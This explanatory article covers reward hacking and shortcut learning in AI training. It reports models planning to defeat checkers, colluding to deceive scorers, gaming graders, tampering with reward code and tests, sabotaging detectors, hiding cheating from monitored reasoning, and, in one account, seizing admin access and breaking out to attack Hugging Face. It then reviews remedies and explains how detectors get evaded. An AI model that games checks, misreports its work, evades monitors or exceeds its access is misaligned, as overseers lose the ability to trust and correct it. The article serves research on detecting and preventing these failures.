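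In 2025, OpenAI researchers found plainer signs of reward hacking by reading the reasoning that models wrote before answering. During training, some models wrote explicit plans to defeat the programs that checked their work. One plan ended with "Let's hack", and another was to "circumvent verify to always return true".

In a much more serious case that came to light in 2026, OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, according to Rogero. They used it first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI did not notice until the system crashed in early July. OpenAI then revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

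Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that roughly 1,200 agents taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents should have worked separately. Rogero concludes that training had reinforced this kind of cooperation. That is plausible, since the exploits were succeeding while training continued, but there was no comparison run without the flaws they exploited.

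Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that incentives of this kind are a predictable result of training. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a mission and loses 2 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The monitor catches 20% of violations. The agent completes the mission 40% of the time when it obeys the rules and 90% of the time when it breaks them. Its average reward is 0.4 for obeying the rules and 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 for breaking them.

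A penalty of 3 would make following the rules earn more reward than breaking them. But if further training taught the agent to evade the monitor in half the cases where it would previously have been caught, breaking the rules would earn 0.6 even with the higher penalty. More training could therefore make the agent less safe. Baum adds that separate safety training may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules in only one. The argument shows which behaviour the rewards favour, but whether the agent learns that behaviour depends on how often it tries it.

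### Models that pursue the grader's approval

OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The boat had no such representation. OpenAI compares reward-seeking with the pneumonia network because in both cases the behaviour looks right in training while the model tracks an undesirable proxy. A reward-seeker's proxy is the grading process itself, so its behaviour could change whenever the grader does.

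OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked for this in o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained copies of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then tested what the model did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so at later stages of its training.

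This result shows more than that a model cheats, because a model that had merely memorised a few tricks would have no reason to change its behaviour when taught something new about the grader. Thaman found that 72% of cheating episodes contained an explicit written rationale, which also suggests more than memorised tricks, although the rationale often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Misunderstanding the task does not fully explain the cheating either. In a 2025 test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. All the rates are multiples of five, so the samples were probably small, and the rise to 95% may be chance.

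### How often current models cheat

Many of the tests published in 2026 found high rates of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated. It counted attempts to find published solutions, attack systems outside the task or probe the testing software for answers. The Chinese article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the models would not admit it when asked. The institute warned against inferring a human-like intention to deceive. It thought that cheating depended heavily on how developers had trained a model, not only on the model's capability.

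*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved a cheat. The 26.1% figure may understate the models' ability, because some might have solved a task honestly had they not found the answer first. Earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts.

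The share also depends heavily on the task. Rogero cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the review classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its main set of software tasks. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

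These rates do not consistently rise or fall with capability. Cursor's study found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models tests that they can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern, except for Claude models. SpecBench, a May 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheated less. A stronger model can solve more tasks honestly but can also find more ways to cheat, so whether it cheats more or less may depend on task difficulty. Thaman's benchmark supports this, since some models that did not cheat on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

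The newest results are considerably better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on December 1, 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cawley (2026) covered its findings on December 6 in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeated each version five times, and averaged the share of runs with cheating.

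| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

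Comparisons between one developer's models on the same tasks are the best evidence of improvement. The rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, though this comparison is less direct because Flash models are smaller. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1%, in sharp contrast to GPT-5.6 Sol's record in June, but the two results come from different tests.

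Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences between the leading models may not be real. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

Gray Swan's definition is also broad. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using. A user would want to know about this, but it is closer to carelessness with other people's files than to an agent driving a boat in circles to score points.

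A model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still cheat often on difficult ones, where honest attempts often fail. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a hard test with many agents working together, and the tracker's scenarios do not reproduce those conditions. Even so, the cheating rate fell from one Claude model to the next, which is evidence that cheating does not have to rise as models improve.

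### What learned cheating leads to

A model that learns to cheat in small ways may later cheat in more serious ways that its training never covered. An experiment Anthropic described in 2024 tested this with a series of increasingly serious exploits. Researchers first rewarded a model for flattering users about politics, then for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. They had never rewarded it for tampering with this code, but it rewrote the code in only 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%), and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the tampering. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 attempts.

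Supervised training can have a similar effect. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 generated tasks whose prompts explained how the reward would be calculated. After training on examples of cheating that did little harm, a model cheated much more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm. In a human check, 88% of the scenarios that allowed cheating worked as intended, so faulty tasks may explain some of the measured behaviour, but probably not a large increase.

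Anthropic studied a more realistic version in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

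The model's scores on unrelated tests of deception and sabotage worsened at about the time it learned to cheat. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Later training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversation but not in more complex tasks, so it would have passed a check that used only conversations.

The researchers supplied the tricks and selected tasks where the tricks would work, so the result does not show how often this happens in normal training. It does suggest that the model learned something more general than how to end programs. With inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether cheating counts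 as breaking the rules. According to Faisal's summary, Anthropic again found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Cheating can also spread without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of one another's submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated.

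When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat in the record, most agents copied the cheat even if it was labelled "rejected", so the label offered little protection. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Many benchmarks run each agent alone and would miss this effect.

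## Trials of remedies

Designers who suspect a shortcut can change the training examples, their weights, or the loss. They can also accept a flawed training signal and try to change what the model learns from it. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on shortcuts they planted themselves, because they can then measure how much of the shortcut remains.

### Adding examples that contradict the shortcut

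The calculation in bits suggested that about a dozen conflict cases might be enough to outweigh a shortcut. But adding any examples means more training, which might help regardless of what the examples show. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this.

They trained an image network normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then continued training with a faint marker, four pixels square, in the corner of every automobile picture. To measure how much the network relied on the marker, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things. This changed the network's answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% before the training with the marker. After that training, the network recognised only 48.3% of automobiles.

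To repair the network, the researchers added a small set of pictures to its training. About half showed objects other than automobiles with the marker, correctly labeled, and the rest showed automobiles without it. One control used the same pictures and labels but left out the marker, and another used random pictures. In every case the network also trained on 5,000 ordinary pictures per pass, for five passes. The table shows how many percentage points the share of changed answers fell.

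| Pictures added | Marker on things that are not automobiles | Same pictures, no marker | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| 200 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

The controls improved by 8 or 9 points regardless of the number of added pictures, so that much of the improvement probably came from the 5,000 ordinary pictures. The rest came from the pictures that contradicted the shortcut. With 50 added pictures, only about 25 of which contradicted the shortcut, the network changed its answer for about 10% of test pictures and recognised 80.5% of automobiles, but it still relied on the marker far more than it had originally.

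A second experiment supports the same conclusion about which data help. A program searched for the best combination of values for five variables, and in 19 runs it ended up ranking one region above a better one. Ten extra measurements at random places never corrected the ranking. One extra measurement near the better region corrected it in 13 of the runs, and five there corrected it in all 19.

In both experiments the researchers knew what the error was, and Zhang and colleagues say that they offer no method for finding unknown errors. The marker is also easy to add and remove. The paper describes a network trained on real chest X-rays in which every enlarged heart was shown in one view and every normal heart in another. The network scored 98.2% when the view matched the diagnosis as in training and 39.6% when it did not. Zhang and colleagues did not try to repair it.

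### Training on the worst group

If conflict cases are hard to collect, designers can make the few they have count for more. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built Waterbirds to test a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples. Group DRO divides the examples into groups, such as water birds on land, and lowers

the largest of the groups' average losses

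The training program keeps a weight for each group. At every step it multiplies the weight by e^(step size × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the groups with the highest loss soon dominate the gradient.

This can reverse the ranking of the rules. In the cow and camel collection, suppose a model has a margin of 5 when it is right and −5 when it is wrong, and the shape rule misclassifies one photograph in fifty in every group.

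| What the model uses | Average loss | Loss in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0.057 | 5.01 |
| Shape | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Ground, with the conflict cases memorised | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Replacing average loss with worst-group loss shifts the advantage from networks that use the background to networks that use the shape. But a network that can memorise the training examples where the two conflict does best on both measures without learning the shape. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that Group DRO, which minimises worst-group loss, was not enough by itself for large networks because of this problem. When they combined it with a much stronger penalty on large weights, or stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task.

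Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the shortcut and record where it appears. With that information, discarding most of the ordinary examples worked well on CelebA, as did retraining only the last layer on a balanced set. Both take less compute than group DRO.

### Guessing the groups

Some methods try to infer which examples are conflict cases. In Just Train Twice (JTT), designers train a network, collect the examples it gets wrong, and give those examples extra weight when training a second network. This makes sense if the first network's mistakes are mostly conflict cases, as they were on Waterbirds after one pass through the data.

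JTT does not always work. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods on three small artificial tasks. In one, a model had to decide whether two numbers added up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. JTT's average robustness score was 19.0, no better than ordinary training's 19.4. Filtering the data raised the score to 54.6.

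Their own method, SART, looks at the gradient of each example. It calculates A, the cosine of the angle between that gradient and the gradient of a separate validation set, and R, the share of the example's gradient that comes from the final answer rather than the reasoning. With the settings they used, the example's shortcut score and its weight in training are

score = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

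weight = e^(−3 × score)

An example with A = 0 and R = 0.9 would have a score of 0.7 and a weight of 0.12.

Cao and colleagues report significant improvements from SART. The method does not need group labels, but it does need a validation set that follows only the true rule, so the designers must already have data in which the shortcut does not determine the answer. They could use such data more directly, for example by training on them.

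One step of the method also looks mistaken. When A is below 0.3, SART can remove the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. That makes sense if A is negative, because the removed part would have raised the validation loss, but if A is 0.2, it would have lowered the loss. The evidence for the method comes from a model with about 3 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

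### Penalising confidence

Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed for gradient starvation, needs no group labels and no special data. It adds a penalty on the size of the model's output f, so the loss on one example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) × f²

where m is the margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With labels of +1 and −1, f² equals m², and the rate of change of the loss as the margin grows is

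−1 / (1 + e^m) + λm

Under the ordinary loss, a larger margin is always better, but with λ = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.63. The model is then too confident on an ordinary photograph at margin 5, so training reduces that margin. For a conflict case at margin −5, the gradient is 1.5 times as large as under the ordinary loss. A model that uses the shape can give every photograph a margin near 1.63, whereas one that uses the ground gives ordinary photographs and conflict cases opposite margins.

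If there are no conflict cases, the network can reach the right margin using the ground alone. The theory in *Gradient Starvation* still predicts a benefit from the penalty here. It proves that when a linearised network is trained with the penalty, strengthening one feature no longer reduces the network's use of another.

The main experiment used coloured handwritten digits, which the model had to classify as low or high. Colour was correlated with the correct label in the training data but with the opposite label in the test data. A quarter of the labels were wrong at random, so a model that ignored colour could reach at most about 75% accuracy.

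| Method | Test accuracy | Test accuracy when only colour was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% | 9.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 68% | 9.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67% | 49.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation, which trains on several datasets in which colour predicts the label to different degrees, made the network ignore colour. With spectral decoupling, the network still followed colour when shown colour alone, but less confidently, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

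Researchers used the test set to choose the settings for all the methods, including the strength of the penalty. The web page describing the experiment calls this "cheating". It matters a great deal in this task because the test set revealed that colour was the wrong cue. Ordinary training scored 91% on the training data by using colour, well above the 75% available from the digit, so designers who compared scores on data like the training data would have kept the model that used colour.

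On CelebA, a dataset of real photographs, a modified version of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%. A designer would still need some labelled photographs of blond men to measure this gain.

### Careful comparisons

Careful tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with many methods designed to cope with unfamiliar data, including Group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. Models were trained on data from several sources, such as photographs and cartoons, and then tested on a new source. When all the methods were tuned equally carefully, ordinary training did as well as the others on average. Some of the gains reported earlier had apparently come from comparisons with weak baselines.

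This is consistent with the results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers labeled the conflict cases for the method, or at least used such cases to choose its settings. In the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, the methods had no information about which cue would stop working. They had only the source of each picture, which was a poor substitute.

Fixing one shortcut can also make another worse. Zhiheng Li and colleagues studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), using pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the type of car. Methods that reduced a network's reliance on one of these cues often increased its reliance on the other.

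Training against one bad cue can lead a network to adopt another. Suppose designers add photographs of cows on sand to the cow and camel collection, but every cow in the collection wears an ear tag. A rule based on the ground would misclassify the new photographs, but a rule based on ear tags would fit them perfectly. A network that switched to ear tags would therefore pass a test that measures only reliance on the ground. Zhang and colleagues measured only reliance on the marker they had planted, though the recovery in automobile accuracy suggests that their network did not simply switch to another bad cue.

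### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The remedies above are all meant to stop the model from learning unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting allows the behaviour during training but is meant to keep it from persisting afterwards. Developers instruct the model in its training prompts to produce the behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in the tests, and remove that instruction when they deploy the model.

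This plausibly works because behaviour to which the model already assigns a high probability produces little gradient. When training raises the probability p of an answer in the usual way, the gradient on the answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a model would cheat with a probability of 0.1 under a normal prompt and 0.95 when told to cheat. The gradient from an example of cheating is then 18 times smaller with the instruction than without it. The model can also learn to associate cheating with the instruction.

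In Anthropic's experiment with real coding tasks, inoculation prompting largely prevented cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026) tested whether it prevents the cheating itself once the instruction is removed. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on puzzles where it could cheat. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, even with the best of several prompts. Adding a "cheating" direction to the model's activations during training and removing it afterwards gave a similar result.

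### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues designed a method, GRAFT, for cases where a detector catches some kinds of cheating and misses others. It adapts a technique introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) for confining what a network learns to chosen parts of it.

The original model's parameters stay fixed. GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, "retain" and "forget", and trains them as follows:

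1. The model attempts tasks with both sets switched on.
2. Attempts that the detector does not flag update both sets.
3. Attempts that it flags update only the forget set, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, the model trains on tasks where it cannot cheat, with only the retain set switched on. These are called anchor tasks.
5. After training, the developers remove the forget set.

The detector never changes an attempt's reward, so the model earns nothing by evading it.

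Each puzzle gave the model some numbers to combine to reach a target. The model returned a solution and a copy of the test that checked it, and earned the reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the rule that each number must appear once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The detector caught every test that always passed and nothing else. The model had already received some training on examples that included cheating, and it cheated in 4.7% of attempts at the start.

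Without any remedy, the model used tests that always passed in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped using those tests and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it used the always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts while both sets were on, but removing the forget set cut all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. The remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version where cheating was impossible.

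Removing neurons was not enough by itself. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both sets of neurons and then removed one set, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts. In another version of the experiment, where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

It is less clear why GRAFT also suppresses cheating that the detector misses. These attempts earn full reward and update the retain set, so one would expect that set to learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons.

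One possible explanation is that when the detector catches some cheating, the model has less to gain from other tricks. Suppose eight attempts are scored by GRAFT's version of the group formula, which leaves flagged attempts out of the average. If one attempt passes by an undetected trick and the other seven fail, its advantage is 2.65. If four of those seven instead pass by a detected trick, its advantage falls to 1.55. This explanation fits the puzzles, where undetected kinds of cheating never took hold, but not the experiments in which the model kept cheating in undetected ways.

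The forget set may also act like an inoculation prompt, by making all cheating likely and so shrinking the gradient from each example. Or updates from undetected cheating may mostly strengthen features that the forget set already contains. Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this last idea is weak.

The researchers also tested GRAFT in supervised training. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents at work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheats were labeled. They then told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while the original model and a model trained on data with every cheat removed each cheated about 30% of the time. However, users do not always want a model that ignores an instruction. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT's advantage was unclear. The researchers did only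 one training run for each method.

GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than a simple penalty, perhaps because some useful learning goes into the forget set and is lost with it. If the model comes to cheat in every attempt, it produces no honest behaviour for training to reinforce. Undetected kinds of cheating can also survive if what the forget set learns about detected cheating does not extend to them.

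Anchor tasks may also be hard to find. Leaving them out made no significant difference on the puzzles. But in tests of a much smaller model on six toy tasks, performance without anchor tasks fell to almost nothing on two tasks and below the starting model's on a third.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, Ward and colleagues used simple rules with deliberately chosen blind spots as detectors, not language models acting as judges. They also picked tasks on which penalties were known to fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to replace the detector with the difference between the model's activations on about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions. Even the best version of this signal was not precise enough for realistic conditions.

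### When a detector becomes a proxy

The penalty's failure on the puzzles is an example of proxy failure. The designers wanted less cheating, but the penalty rewarded fewer flags, which a model can get either by cheating less or by cheating in ways the detector misses.

In a simple example from the toy tasks, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earned 1, and a flaw in the reward added 0.1 for words like "actually" and "indeed". The detector flagged "actually" but not "indeed". The last column assumes a penalty of 0.5 for each flagged answer.

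| Answer | Reward | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | 1.1 |

No penalty, however large, makes the honest answer the best one. Ward and colleagues trained a model with a penalty, and it consistently wrote "indeed". Across the six toy tasks, discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them also left high rates of undetected cheating, because the undetected cheats still received the most reward among the remaining attempts.

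As with other errors in a reward, random misses would do less harm than misses the model can learn to trigger. If this detector missed half of all such words at random, an answer containing one would receive 0.85 on average, which is less than the reward for the honest answer.

Training against a detector also makes it useless as a check. Before training, a flag rate of zero on the puzzles would have been fairly good evidence that a model was honest, because the detector caught one of the most common ways to cheat. After training with the penalty, the flag rate was zero, but the model cheated in about a quarter of its attempts.

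Google saw something similar when it examined how training affects a model's written reasoning, which people can read to look for cheating. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the company analysed an existing small training run in which the grader could see the reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

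During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common. But features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

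If cheating rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned cheats would have grown from about 11 to 46, while mentioned cheats fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.
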